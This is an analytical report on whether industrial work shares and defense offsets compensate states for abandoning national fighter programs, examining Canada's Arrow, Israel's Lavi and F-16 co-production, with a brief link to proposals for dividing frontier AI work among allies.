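# Industrial Work Shares as Compensation for Forgoing National Programs: The F-35, Defense Offsets and Frontier AI

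## What work shares and offsets are, and when they compensate

A state that buys a major weapon from abroad often also gets production work for local firms, technology, or investment unrelated to defense. A work share is the part of a joint product's development, production or repair that one country's firms do, usually given as a percentage of value. An offset is work, technology or investment that a seller promises the buying country as a condition of an arms sale. Both are common in the fighter trade, where few states can afford a national program, meaning a weapon that the state designs and controls itself. The F-35, a fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries, is the best-known case. Some proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would divide work among allies in a similar way, in the hope that an ally with a share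 will not build a rival system. Whether a share of the work can persuade a state not to build its own system depends first on what the state would be giving up.

### Build, import or join

A state that wants an advanced fighter can import one, join a foreign program, or build its own. Joining can mean producing the aircraft under license or developing it jointly. *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, an article Moravcsik wrote at the end of the Cold War, ranks the four options from least to most independent: import, licensed production, joint development, and national design and production. For most states, more independence costs more, because a fighter has high fixed costs and a single air force buys few aircraft. Moravcsik put fixed costs at 30 to 40 percent of the total for a new fighter that one European country develops alone. The article also gives a rule of thumb for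 aerospace that the unit price falls by 15 to 20 percent each time output doubles. By that rule, three doublings, from 200 aircraft to 1,600, would cut the unit price to between 51 and 61 percent of its starting level. The economist Keith Hartley counted eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO. If the governments concerned had settled on one, they would have paid a single research and development bill and shared a run of more than 2,500 aircraft.

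European governments knew this and still built most of their weapons at home. Moravcsik estimates that in the late 1980s France bought about 80 percent of its major weapons from domestic producers, and Britain about 75 percent.

One explanation is security. Morrow's *Arms versus allies* (1993) argues that a nation can make itself safer by building arms, which takes resources from the rest of the economy, or by forming alliances, which means abandoning interests that conflict with the ally's. Kapstein (2005), in *Capturing Fortress Europe*, a paper on the F-35's international structure, applied this general argument to buying weapons. Producing weapons at home is expensive but reliable, while importing them is quicker but riskier, because a foreign supplier can stop deliveries during a war. Kapstein infers that states would always prefer autonomy if they had the technology and money, with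 joint programs second best and imports last.

Moravcsik doubted that security matters so much. The list of equipment that European governments could not buy abroad purely for security reasons was reportedly quite short, and politicians cared more about jobs, investment, technological spin-offs and exports. The disagreement matters because a foreign program can replace jobs and some of the technology, but is much less able to replace the freedom to modify a fighter or keep it flying without anyone's permission. A state that wants its own program for those freedoms will be hard to compensate with contracts.

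### The forms that the work takes

In licensed production, a firm makes a foreign weapon, or more often a component of one, using technical information bought from the original manufacturer. Kapstein recounts that the United States once bought a license for the technology of the Harrier, a British jet that can land vertically, and that the American firm McDonnell Douglas reworked the design for the Marine Corps.

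In co-production, the buying country makes all or part of a weapon designed elsewhere. Many writers use the term loosely for any production under license, but the US Commerce Department reserves it for work under an agreement between governments. In 1975 Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway agreed with General Dynamics to co-produce the F-16, an American fighter. Co-development starts earlier, with governments funding and designing a weapon together, as Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain did with the Eurofighter.

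Partners in a joint program then need a rule for dividing the work. Under guaranteed return, known in Europe as *juste retour*, a country's firms get work in proportion to what its government pays or buys. If Britain pledges 10 percent of the development cost, British firms expect 10 percent of the work. The rule is easy to defend in a parliament, but it can give work to firms that are not the best at it. OCCAR's *Policies & Methods*, a statement by the European organization that manages joint arms programs, explains that rigid work shares had deprived its members of some of the benefits of competition. In Article 5 of OCCAR's founding convention, the members therefore agreed to stop calculating each country's return program by program and to seek a balance over many programs and years.

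GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the F-35 program awarded work by "best value". Suppliers competed on price and quality, with no national quotas. When partner governments complained about contracts their firms had lost, they were told that the firms had bid far above the competitive range. The US government did not guarantee that any partner would earn back its contribution.

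Offsets come with a sale, whether or not there is a joint program. A direct offset concerns the weapon being sold, and an indirect offset concerns anything else. Under the US reporting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting of Offsets Agreements in Sales of Weapon Systems* (1994), for example, an American firm provides a direct offset when it hires a company in the buying country to make a component of the weapon, and an indirect one when it arranges a line of credit so that the company can make an unrelated product.

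All these arrangements create dependence, and dependence invites hold-up, in which one party exploits another's reliance on it to extract better terms after the other has committed itself. Kapstein gives the example of a partner that makes the tail of the F-35 and refuses to deliver until it gets more money, technology or work. No contract written at the start can cover every dispute over a program that lasts decades. The manufacturer can also extract better terms from a state that has closed its own program, knowing that the state can no longer walk away easily.

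### How sellers earn offset credit

An offset agreement usually sets the seller's obligation as a percentage of the contract price, and the seller meets it by earning credit. The buying government may apply a multiplier, which credits an activity at more than its actual cost, to steer the seller toward things it wants. *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives an example in its glossary. A firm makes a $1 million sale with a 120 percent offset, so it owes $1.2 million. The buyer badly wants a certain technology and offers a multiplier of six for it. The firm transfers technology worth $200,000 and receives $1.2 million in credit, which meets its full obligation.

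The Bureau's longer example is also invented. Nation A buys ten KS-340 jet fighters from Company B for $500 million, with a 100 percent offset. Company B discharges the obligation like this:

| Activity | Type | Actual value ($ million) | Multiplier | Credit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and know-how to repair and maintain the jets | Direct | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Jet components made in Nation A under license | Direct | 240 | None | 240 |
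| Marble statues bought for resale | Indirect | 45 | None | 45 |
| Submarine technology | Indirect | 35 | None | 35 |
| Total | | 350 | | 500 |

Company B has met a $500 million obligation with $350 million of activity. Nation A may still be content, because its government set the multiplier in the belief that domestic repair was vital to national security, and it may well value that ability at more than $30 million. But when a minister announces a 100 percent offset, the figure refers to credit, which the buyer's own officials defined. US firms reported a multiplier greater than one on only about 12 percent of their offset transactions from 1993 to 2015.

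Company B gets components and statues in return for a large part of the $350 million, so even that sum is not a gift. It is unclear who bears the cost of the rest, since a seller that expects an offset demand can raise its price. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft seller that trains plant managers in the buying country, and says this distorts the true price of the aircraft. US policy calls offsets "economically inefficient and trade distorting" and forbids federal agencies from committing American firms to them. But the firms told the Bureau that they usually cannot make the sale without an offset.

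### The compensation test

Credit and contract totals therefore cannot settle whether a state did well to join. The better comparison sets what the state gains by joining against what its own program would have been worth to it. Joining pays if

S + (p × G) > V

S is the cost saved, which is what the national program would have cost minus what the state pays for the foreign aircraft, including anything the seller adds to cover offsets. G is the net gain from the promised work, and p is the chance that the seller keeps the promise. V is the value of what the national program would provide beyond a fighter, since the state gets a fighter either way. V includes autonomy above all, but also design skills, exports of the state's own choosing, and an aircraft suited to its needs.

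G is the term that governments most often get wrong, because they substitute contract turnover, the amount the foreign manufacturer pays local firms. Some of that money leaves the country again to buy materials and parts, and the rest pays for workers and capital that had other uses. An aerospace engineer who earns $100,000 on F-35 parts, and would have earned $90,000 designing trains, adds $10,000 to the national income. The net gain is the sum of such differences, plus the value of any skills the firms carry into later work, minus any subsidy the state paid to help them win the contract. It can be large where skilled people would otherwise be out of work, but may be very small in a busy economy. Job totals also ignore what people would otherwise have been doing. When Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, advertised some 3,400 British jobs during the development phase, the figure did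 not measure how many of those people would have been unemployed. The same deduction applies to the jobs in a national program when a government estimates V.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state wants 100 fighters. Its own program would cost $20 billion and the foreign aircraft would cost $12 billion, so S is $8 billion. The manufacturer promises $10 billion in contracts. Local firms would spend $4 billion of that on imports. The other $6 billion would go to workers and capital that could have earned $5 billion elsewhere, a gain of $1 billion. Lasting skills add another $1 billion, so G is $2 billion. If the promise has a 50% chance of being kept, p × G is $1 billion, and joining is worth $9 billion. A government that counted the full value of the contracts as gain and treated the promise as certain would calculate $18 billion.

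The state's best choice now depends on V. If its own program is worth less than $8 billion to it, the saving alone is enough reason to join, even with no work. If the program is worth more than $10 billion, a promise of this size is not enough, even if it is certain to be kept. The work can change the decision only when V is between those figures, and then the decision depends on how likely the promise is to be kept. At a V of $9.5 billion, for example, joining is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75 percent. In practice, nobody can observe V, because autonomy has no market price, so a government can attach almost any figure to it.

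The chance of delivery, p, is easier to study, although it is a simplification because a seller may deliver only half of what it promised. Nearly 95 percent of the offset agreements that US firms reported for 2015 included penalties for non-performance, such as damages or a larger obligation, while other agreements require only the seller's "best effort". But penalties enforce the credit a seller must earn, and a seller can earn full credit with work that brings the buyer little net gain. Most F-35 partners had a different kind of protection, according to GAO, because they could withdraw from the development phase if their industrial participation was unsatisfactory, though this right is worth most to a state that still has an alternative.

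### Three situations

The result of the test depends on where the state starts. Some states cancel a program they already have, as Canada did with the Arrow and Israel with the Lavi, both fighters of their own design. The government can't recover money already spent, so S counts only the cost of finishing. If the state in the example had already spent $6 billion of its $20 billion, finishing would take $14 billion, S would fall to $2 billion, and joining would be worth $3 billion instead of $9 billion. Cancelling then makes sense only if the remaining cost has grown, the program has lost much of its value, or the offer from abroad is very good. But cancellation also puts a whole design team out of work at once, and replacement contracts bring a larger net gain when those engineers have few comparable jobs to go to.

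A state may also decline a program that it could have carried out. Here S is the full saving, but V depends on an aircraft that was never built. Kapstein's two requirements, technology and money, offer a rough check on whether the country had a real option to build, which would have taken firms able to design a fighter and a budget that could pay for it. Governments have a motive to exaggerate both, because a believable threat to build lets them demand more compensation for not building.

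Many buyers could never have had a program of their own, so V plays no part in their decision, and they are only choosing between foreign aircraft. Contracts may still be worth having, and may well decide which aircraft the state buys, but they work as a discount on the purchase, since the state has given up nothing it could have built.

A work share compensates a state for restraint only if the state cancelled a program, or declined a feasible one, and would not have done so without the work. A government will drop a program that costs more to finish than it is worth even if no contracts are offered, though it will gladly accept them. Useful evidence includes whether the government asked for the work before it decided, and what it did if the work failed to arrive. If a program stays closed after the promise of work is broken, the evidence is ambiguous, because the contracts may never have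 mattered, or the engineers may have moved on and left the state unable to restart the program.

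## Canada's Arrow and Israel's Lavi: what was offered after cancellation

Canada and Israel each designed and flew a fighter, then cancelled it before any aircraft entered service. The American government wanted both countries to rely on American weapons instead. In return, Canadian firms received a chance to bid for US military contracts, with no promised amount, while Israel received a sum that Congress wrote into law year after year.

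### The Arrow

The CF-105 Arrow was a supersonic interceptor designed to shoot down Soviet bombers crossing Canada. Its maker, Avro Canada, had already built nearly 700 CF-100s, an earlier Canadian-designed interceptor, so the country had the designers and the factory that a national program needs. The Arrow first flew in March 1958 and came close to twice the speed of sound in tests.

That September, Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government cut the program back. It stopped work on the Arrow's special fire-control system and missile, switched to American equipment already in production, and promised to review the aircraft itself by the end of March. It also decided to install two American air defense systems in Canada, the Bomarc anti-aircraft missile and SAGE, a system for directing the defenses.

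*Extract from Cabinet Conclusions* (1959), in the government's published Documents on Canadian External Relations, gives the figures ministers had in February. Avro was now offering 100 aircraft for $781 million, or $7.81 million each, down from $12.6 million each. Officials estimated that if work stopped in mid-February, development would have cost $325 million and cancellation another $45 million. Canada's defense budget was about $1 billion a year, and its squadrons in Europe needed new aircraft that might cost $500 million.

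Military leaders were not fully united. The Chiefs of Staff had "grave doubts" that so few aircraft would be worth their cost, because missiles were replacing bombers as the main threat. But the chief of the air staff still wanted 100 to 115 interceptors and did not know where they would come from. George Pearkes, the defense minister, thought the bomber threat was fading fast. He described the Bomarc missile as cheaper insurance, especially since the United States had agreed to pay $91 million of the $110.8 million cost of two squadrons. No minister present at the February 14 Cabinet meeting opposed ending the Arrow, and Diefenbaker announced the cancellation on February 20.

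Avro dismissed 14,000 people immediately, according to the Canadian Museum of History's *The Avro Arrow is cancelled*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Avro Arrow* puts the loss at 25,000 jobs or more, including indirect jobs at suppliers and elsewhere.

### A chance to bid

Canadian firms that wanted to replace this work with American contracts were at a disadvantage, because the Buy American Act makes US agencies favor domestic goods and import duties raised the price of Canadian goods. But the head of a department can waive the preference when buying American would be against the public interest. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*, a background paper for a March 1959 meeting of President Eisenhower's cabinet, describes how the Air Force had done this for Canada in 1950. Canadian firms could compete for almost any Air Force contract, except those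 for food and clothing, without duty or a price penalty. The Army and Navy had waived the preference only for particular items, and the Pentagon now planned to have all three services list items of "mutual interest" that Canadians could bid for.

Under the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *Defence Production Sharing Agreement between Canada and the United States of America* (1956), the US military departments placed their orders with the Corporation, a Canadian government company, which contracted the work to Canadian firms. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Defence development sharing agreement between Canada and the United States of America* extended the arrangement to research and development.

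None of this gave Canada a guaranteed share of the work. The Air Force had consistently opposed one and wanted to decide each award on competence, cost and delivery dates. The F-35 program later took much the same approach under "best value". The Canadians feared that their firms would pour the concrete for Bomarc and SAGE sites while American firms made the electronics and missiles. Canada's share of the air defense package was $125 million, mostly for construction that Canadian contractors would have done anyway.

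By March 1959 the new effort had produced only about $6.7 million in Bomarc subcontracts, less than the price of a single Arrow. Pentagon officials said this was because Canadian firms lacked security clearances and access to classified information, American buyers knew little about what the firms could do, and the weapons were already well into production. The officials expected Canada's electronics industry to do reasonably well over time, but they thought the chances of winning major airframe work by open competition were "remote".

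The arrangement became more reciprocal in the early 1960s, when Canada agreed to buy its large weapons from American suppliers if its own industry could not make them, the price was not prohibitive, and Canadian component makers could sell to the American defense market tariff-free. The two governments also came to aim for a rough balance in defense trade over the long term. This aim limits the value of Canada's access to the American market, because its sales are meant to roughly match its purchases.

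Military trade between the two countries had been uneven before the cancellation. Direct US purchases in Canada reached $250 million in 1952 and 1953, when the United States was ordering radar equipment during the Korean War, then averaged less than $50 million a year. Over the four years before the paper, the United States bought $205 million of military goods directly from Canada and sold it $131 million. Those totals left out large subcontracts, such as the $230 million that Western Electric had placed in Canada since 1955 for a chain of Arctic radars. They also overstated what Canada kept, since the Pentagon estimated that at least 20 percent of the cost of technical items went back to the United States for components. American orders grew in the 1960s for reasons unrelated to the Arrow, particularly the Vietnam War.

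### Whether the access was payment for the Arrow

Nelson Voice repeats a popular theory that Canada agreed to cancel the Arrow in exchange for production-sharing concessions from the United States. The dates make a simple exchange unlikely. The two countries had agreed at Hyde Park in 1941 that each would supply the other with the defense goods it could make best. A joint statement in 1950 called for removing barriers to that trade, the Air Force waiver came the same year, and the agreement on contract procedures dates from July 1956. American planners had also taken a close interest in Canada's aircraft industry early in the Cold War (Aronsen 1991).

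Some evidence supports the other side. Pentagon officials wrote in the March 1959 paper that Canada's decision was "predicated in part" on agreements giving it better chances to share in production. They traced Canada's strong interest in production sharing to the cuts of September 1958, and officials of the two countries began meeting regularly about it the following month. Canada therefore asked for work before it made the final decision.

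The Cabinet minutes suggest that the prospect of American work mattered more to how ministers presented the cancellation than to their decision to cancel. They wanted the announcement to say as much as possible about production sharing, but they went ahead knowing they could give Parliament no firm assurance about the scale of American orders. The Pentagon paper was meant to persuade Eisenhower's cabinet that production sharing needed high-level support, which gave the Pentagon reason to stress how much Canada was relying on it. The best reading is that Canada's access to American orders had separate and older origins, and that the end of the Arrow made both governments try harder to use it.

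According to the paper, Canada's deputy minister of defence production had warned that if production sharing failed, Canada would have to spend its limited budget on whatever it could make itself, whether or not that was best for the defense of North America. This threat was about the next program, and it fits the terms of the early 1960s, under which Canada bought American systems as long as its firms could sell into the American market. It suggests a different kind of bargain, in which the contracts did more to discourage a successor to the Arrow than to end the Arrow itself.

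### What Canada lost and kept

Canada never designed another fighter. Canadair, a Montreal firm, built an American fighter under license for Canada's squadrons in Europe, and the country's later fighters were also American designs. Canada is now reviewing its F-35 order, and the alternative is a Swedish aircraft.

Avro Canada closed in 1962. Many of its engineers had already gone to the United States, where NASA was eager to hire them. Losing a design team like this does more harm than a count of jobs shows, because engineers who have worked together on a complete aircraft are hard to reassemble. Canada kept other parts of its aerospace industry, including engines, and Canadair later moved into business jets. This work employed many skilled people, but it did not require the ability to design a supersonic fighter and fit its weapons.

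Critics of the cancellation also point to what Canada bought instead. *There Never Was an Arrow*, in The Canadian Encyclopedia, describes the Bomarc missiles as useless without nuclear warheads and says the government then acquired American Voodoo interceptors that its own air staff had earlier judged inferior. Canada did need a crewed interceptor, and Pearkes had been too confident. Buying the Voodoos used up some of the claimed saving, but that doesn't show that 100 Arrows were worth $781 million.

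The compensation test counts only the cost of finishing, so it excludes the $325 million already spent. Cancelling saved $781 million less about $45 million in charges, or $736 million before the cost of any replacement. To justify continuing, the Arrow needed to provide autonomy, skills and other benefits worth nearly three-quarters of a year's defense spending, beyond what the replacement provided. Ministers might have valued the design team more highly if they had considered the next thirty years, but they also saw little prospect of selling the aircraft because the United States already had 800 supersonic interceptors in service and money for at least 650 more. The saving was large enough to justify cancellation without any work from the United States. With p unknown and the first contracts worth a few million dollars, p × G could hardly have changed that result.

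### The Lavi and its American money

Israel started the Lavi partly because it could not get a work share in an American fighter. It asked to co-produce the F-16 in the 1970s and turned to an aircraft of its own only after the Carter administration refused, according to *The Lavi Is a Target of U.S. Anger*, an August 1987 report by JTA, a Jewish news agency. Supporters of a national aircraft also hoped it would keep engineers in Israel, earn export revenue and reduce American political influence. Another advantage was that Arab air forces could not buy an Israeli fighter, whereas the United States sold its advanced fighters to several of them.

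Israel's government approved the Lavi in 1980 as a fairly simple aircraft to replace older jets, but the design grew into something comparable to the F-16. American aid paid for $1.33 billion of the $1.46 billion spent on the Lavi through March 1987, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1987), whose figures include forecasts for the last months. Israel had to spend most US military aid in the United States, but from fiscal year 1984 Congress let it spend part of the money at home to develop the Lavi.

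About 120 American companies also held contracts for the Lavi, including Grumman for the wings and tail, Pratt & Whitney for the engines, and Lear Siegler for the flight-control computer. Israel could not export the fighter without US permission. Although the Lavi was a national program in its design, Israel depended on the United States for money, parts and markets, so it had less autonomy to lose by canceling the aircraft.

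### Two estimates of the cost

In 1985 Israel's defense minister, Yitzhak Rabin, and the Pentagon agreed to an American review of the program, led by Dov Zakheim, a Pentagon official responsible for planning and resources. In *The Lavi Program* (1986), the U.S. Department of Defense accepted that Israel needed such an aircraft and expected it to perform well, but concluded that Israel had seriously underestimated the cost. The department estimated the total for development, production and operation at $20.6 billion in 1985 prices, compared with Israel's estimate of $14.7 billion. It estimated the flyaway cost, which is the recurring cost of making one aircraft without development or later support, at $22.1 million, compared with Israel's $15.2 million.

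Israeli officials replied that the Americans had not accounted for differences between the two countries' industries. The Pentagon answered that its analysts had asked for cost data, never received any, and so relied on comparisons with American firms.

GAO found fault with both estimates. It raised an Israeli flyaway figure of $14.5 million in 1984 prices to almost $17.4 million by adjusting for inflation and adding the cost of design changes and tooling that American accountants would have included. It also questioned $4.3 million of the Pentagon's figure, which would fall to $17.8 million without it. For an hour of engineering work, for instance, the Pentagon had assumed $47 and Israel about $26, while GAO calculated about $32 from the program's records. The two corrected figures are only about $0.4 million apart, although GAO thought that some other Israeli estimates were still too low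 and neither side had allowed for long delays. The Pentagon objected that the lower figure held only for 300 aircraft, and that Israel now planned at most 150.

Even at the corrected unit cost, the Lavi would exceed its budget. Israel had limited spending on the aircraft to $550 million a year, and GAO found that the lowest estimate was above that limit. At 6 percent inflation, spending would pass $1 billion in 1990, when total US military aid to Israel was expected to be $1.8 billion. Israeli officials told GAO that they hoped for more American money in the 1990s.

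Criticism also grew inside Israel. The Finance Ministry argued that the remaining cost of 75 Lavis was $2 billion more than the price of 75 F-16s, according to JTA's *Finance Ministry Claims Lavi Jet Project Will Cost $2 Billion More* (1987). The state comptroller told parliament that the cabinet had repeatedly backed the aircraft based on incorrect cost figures, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Tuesday, June 30, 1987*.

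### The price of keeping the work in Israel

In December 1986 Zakheim's office finished a second study, of aircraft Israel could buy instead of the Lavi. It looked at ways to supply 300 aircraft while giving Israeli firms as much work as possible. The figures below are from the U.S. Department of Defense, in 1985 prices. The AV-8B is the American version of the Harrier.

| Option | Program cost ($ billion) | Labor (million hours) |
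|---|---|---|
| Lavi, remaining cost | 11.8 (US estimate) or 8.0 (Israeli estimate) | 96 |
| F-16 | 4.7 | 43 to 55 |
| F-16 with Lavi electronics | 5.8 | 68 to 80 |
| AV-8B | 7.4 | 39 |
| 50 F-15s and 250 AV-8Bs | 8.2 | 40 |
| F/A-18 | 9.5 | 31 |

The F-16 with Lavi electronics came closest to replacing the industrial program. Israel Aircraft Industries, the state-owned maker of the Lavi, would have been prime contractor for production under license, and the arrangement would have kept 71 to 83 percent of the Lavi's estimated labor. By the American figures, it would have cost half as much as finishing the Lavi. But the extra Israeli work would have added 25 million hours of labor and about $1.2 billion compared with the ordinary F-16, and Israel would have had to cover that cost within the same aid budget.

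The ordinary F-16 also had a lower flyaway cost, at $14.6 million. Adding the Lavi's electronics raised that to $16.9 million, only slightly below GAO's corrected figures for the Lavi. The stronger argument for switching was therefore that Israel would not have to finish the Lavi's development and tooling and would face less risk of delay.

### Bargaining over the package

Rabin came to Washington at the end of June 1987 to negotiate. *S-W-C Breakfast 7/1* (Cockell, 1987), a declassified note by a White House official, records what Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said about the visit over breakfast on July 1. Israel wanted two more years of offsets at $200 million a year, and the United States was proposing $75 million for one year. Weinberger did not want to go beyond two years at $75 million and thought the United States should not have to pay anything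 for an aircraft it had advised against in 1981. He thought co-production would help take care of Israel's skilled workers. Shultz wanted to "put a package together that will get the program cancelled."

The note is unusually direct evidence of an attempt to persuade a country to give up its own aircraft by offering something in return. Two American cabinet members discussed what to offer Israel for cancelling the Lavi before Israel had made that decision. The surviving Canadian papers show officials trying to find work for the aircraft industry after Canada's government had already turned against the Arrow.

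In August Weinberger warned a group of Jewish leaders that the United States would refuse any additional military aid for the Lavi if Israel went ahead. The US offer at about the same time included 75 to 100 F-16Cs, with research and development charges waived to reduce the price, and permission to spend $300 million of each year's military aid in Israel.

The Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11 on August 30 to end the program. The evening before, the American ambassador had delivered a ten-point letter to the prime minister, the foreign minister and Rabin. According to JTA's *U.S. Pledges to Help Israel Find Alternative to Discontinued Lavi*, the letter reportedly let Israel use military aid to pay for cancelled contracts and raised the amount it could spend at home to $400 million a year. After the vote, the State Department confirmed that it had offered inducements, including possible co-production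 of the Agile Falcon, a planned new version of the F-16. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Weinberger had confirmed the $400 million in a letter to Rabin.

### What arrived

Help with the termination costs came quickly. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1989) found that Israel spent $430.5 million of US military aid on the Lavi after the cancellation. About $263 million went to closing contracts, and the other $168 million paid for work that continued, including some of the Lavi's electronics, a technology demonstrator and upgrades to 30 F-15 engines. American companies received slightly more than half of the total. The money came from Israel's existing aid, so the concession was to let Israel spend it this way.

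The permission to spend aid inside Israel lasted far longer. Simon (2026) describes it as compensation created after the Lavi's cancellation, but GAO's *Military Aid to Israel* (1991) reports that Congress established it in fiscal year 1984 to fund the Lavi. The size of the compensation therefore depends on whether the permission would have continued after the cancellation anyway. If so, Israel gained an extra $100 million a year of spending at home. If not, the whole $400 million was compensation.

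The amount stayed at $400 million a year from 1988 to 1990 and was $475 million a year from 1991 to 1998, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *History & Overview of U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel*. It was still $450.3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). A 2016 agreement phases it out by fiscal year 2028. Few promises of industrial work have lasted four decades. This one did because it was funded by annual appropriations and did not depend on a manufacturer's willingness to place orders.

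But the amount overstates the gain, because total aid did not rise and each dollar Israel spent at home left one less for American weapons. GAO called the program "tantamount to a cash transfer" and found that Israeli defense spending had not grown by the full amount, because Israel would have bought some of the same things anyway. Of the $475 million Israel claimed for fiscal year 1990, about $197 million paid for aircraft maintenance, ammunition and fuel. Another $77 million supported the Merkava, Israel's own tank, and smaller sums went to missiles, drones and electronics. GAO concluded that the money had allowed Israel to maintain its defense industry, but very few of the listed purchases would have kept a team of fighter designers together.

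Israel got much less co-production than it had been offered. It bought more F-16s, but they were built in Texas, with Israeli firms supplying parts and equipment. The United States never built the Agile Falcon.

### The engineers and their later work

More than 5,000 of Israel Aircraft Industries' 22,000 employees had worked on the Lavi, including about 1,500 engineers. The CIA's *The Impact of Cancelling the Lavi on Israel's Aircraft Industry* (October 1987) forecast that up to 3,000 people would be laid off and that many of them would find jobs at other high-technology firms or in the military. The company had planned to dismiss as many as 1,500 people even before the cancellation, so the cancellation does not account for all of the losses.

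The Israeli government let the company keep its full Lavi funding for the year, about $200 million, and promised it $100 million a year afterward. The money was supposed to develop technology for a later Israeli fighter, already known as the Lavi 2000.

The effects varied widely within the company. The electronics division had done much of the work on the Lavi's radar and other systems, could use most of it elsewhere, and considered the cancellation a minor setback. Drones were already selling well. The company also wanted American money for the Arrow, an anti-ballistic missile unrelated to the Canadian aircraft, and the analysts thought the end of the Lavi would free Israeli funds for it. The United States did become a long-term partner in Israeli missile defense and now provides $500 million a year for it.

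Aircraft design did worse. The engineering division had designed most of the airframe, and the analysts expected most of the job losses to be there and the company to become less able to design future aircraft. As many as 500 Lavi engineers approached a South African company that was modernizing Mirage fighters. A US embassy official later told GAO that some highly skilled workers had emigrated and that this had hurt Israel's economy.

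Israel has not built the Lavi 2000 or any other fighter since the cancellation. Its fleet is almost entirely American-made, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026). Israeli engineers have adapted American aircraft extensively and fitted them with Israeli electronics and weapons. Israel kept more valuable skills in military aviation than Canada did, in large part because it had other weapons programs ready to take on people from the Lavi.

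### Whether Israel was compensated

Moshe Arens, an aeronautical engineer and former defense minister, never accepted the decision to cancel the Lavi. In *Who shot down the Lavi*, he argued that it was the best fighter in the world at the time and the product of thousands of engineers and scientists. Weinberger had called it a "good second rate aircraft", not as good as the F-16, but the Pentagon's study rated the F-16 as equivalent to the Lavi's expected performance. Nobody could settle the disagreement because only prototypes of the Lavi were flying.

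The economic case for canceling the Lavi is firmer. A reviewer of Zakheim's memoir in Middle East Quarterly thought Zakheim was too quick to see bad faith in the Lavi's supporters, but agreed that Israel could get more aircraft for less money by buying American ones. The Israeli air force had long opposed the Lavi for the same reason. The embassy official who regretted the loss of engineers also told GAO that Israel had not suffered militarily, since it could buy F-16s.

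By the Pentagon's estimates, replacing the Lavi with F-16s carrying the Lavi's electronics would have saved $6 billion. With Israel's own estimate of the Lavi's cost, the saving falls to $2.2 billion. Cancellation charges reduce both figures slightly. Even if every Israeli cost figure was right, Arens and his allies would have had to value the program's remaining benefits at more than $2 billion to justify the program. That is conceivable for a country that had experienced arms embargoes, though the Lavi's American engines and wings would have left Israel exposed to another one.

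How much Israel saved by cancelling the Lavi depended on Washington. If Congress had increased aid to cover the aircraft's rising costs, as some Israeli officials hoped, American taxpayers would have borne them and Israel would have saved little by cancelling. Because the administration insisted that aid would stay at $1.8 billion, Israel could cover those costs only by buying fewer other weapons. The refusal raised S for Israel, probably by more than the promised work added through p × G. An extra $100 million a year of spending in Israel would take ten years to reach $1 billion in turnover, and the net gain would be a fraction of that.

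Still, with a majority of one, a modest inducement could have been enough. Moshe Nissim, the finance minister, was the only minister from the right-wing Likud party who voted to cancel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History*. His ministry had spent months attacking the cost, and he would probably have voted the same way without the American letter. The offer more plausibly influenced Rabin, who bargained over it in Washington before turning publicly against the aircraft, but he also had to fund everything else in the defense budget.

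## How work was divided on the F-16 and the F-35

When Israel asked to co-produce the F-16, four small NATO countries already had that right or were close to getting it. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway chose the aircraft together in June 1975, on condition that their own firms would help build it, and they received a guaranteed percentage of the work. About two decades later, three of the four joined the program that became the F-35, which let their firms compete for work but did not guarantee them any.

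### The F-16 and its guaranteed percentages

The four countries were choosing among foreign fighters: the American YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes, the Swedish Viggen, and a version of the French Mirage F1. *Sharing the Defense Burden* (Staats, 1977), a report to Congress by the head of GAO, lists their conditions for an American offer. The United States had to buy the same aircraft for its own air force and base many of them in Europe. It also had to run the program itself, so that the buyers would not have to deal with the manufacturer, and ensure production work for European firms. The US Air Force had no formal requirement for such a fighter at the time, but it supported choosing between the two prototypes sooner to encourage the Europeans to buy American.

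Under the agreement, the four countries would buy 348 aircraft and the United States 650. European firms would receive contracts worth 40 percent of the value of the European aircraft, 10 percent of the value of the American ones, and 15 percent of the value of any sold to other countries. Without exports, these contracts were worth 58 percent of what the four governments were spending. If every aircraft cost the same, that was the value of about 204 aircraft, 139 from the European order and 65 from the American one. For the contracts to match the full purchase price, General Dynamics would have needed to sell about 960 aircraft to other countries. Washington had approved a sale of 160 to Iran, but the 1979 revolution ended it.

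The guarantee applied only where European prices were "reasonably competitive". The governments' steering committee chose not to define that phrase and left the first judgment to General Dynamics and to Pratt & Whitney, the engine maker. At least eight European firms were originally supposed to make six major radar components, but their first bids were much higher than American prices. The program then gave each country a single component to make in a long production run. This reduced the total value of European radar work and brought prices down to a level officials would accept. Officials had meant to sign the European contracts by October 1975 but did not sign the first until July 1976. To keep deliveries on schedule, General Dynamics had to make almost all the parts for at least the first 11 European aircraft.

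*Multinational Coproduction of Military Aerospace Systems* (Rich, Stanley and colleagues, 1981), a RAND study for the US Air Force, estimated that co-production cost the four governments about 34 percent more than buying F-16s directly from the United States. Even on the most favorable assumptions, European contractors could match American costs on less than a third of the airframe and electronics items it examined. American contractors also typically added 35 to 40 percent in administrative charges to items they bought from European subcontractors.

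The four European governments paid roughly 44 cents extra for each dollar of guaranteed work, assuming the agreed price already included the 34 percent premium for co-production. The agreement set that price at $6.091 million per aircraft, which the Europeans considered a firm ceiling and the Americans only a goal. At that price, 348 aircraft cost about $2.1 billion, including a premium of roughly $540 million, and the guaranteed work was worth about $1.2 billion. By the compensation test, co-production was better than a direct purchase only if the net gain from the work, including lasting skills, was at least 44 percent of its contract value. That is a demanding requirement, although export orders would have lowered it. Rich and colleagues left the judgment to the European governments, which also valued stable employment and modern factories.

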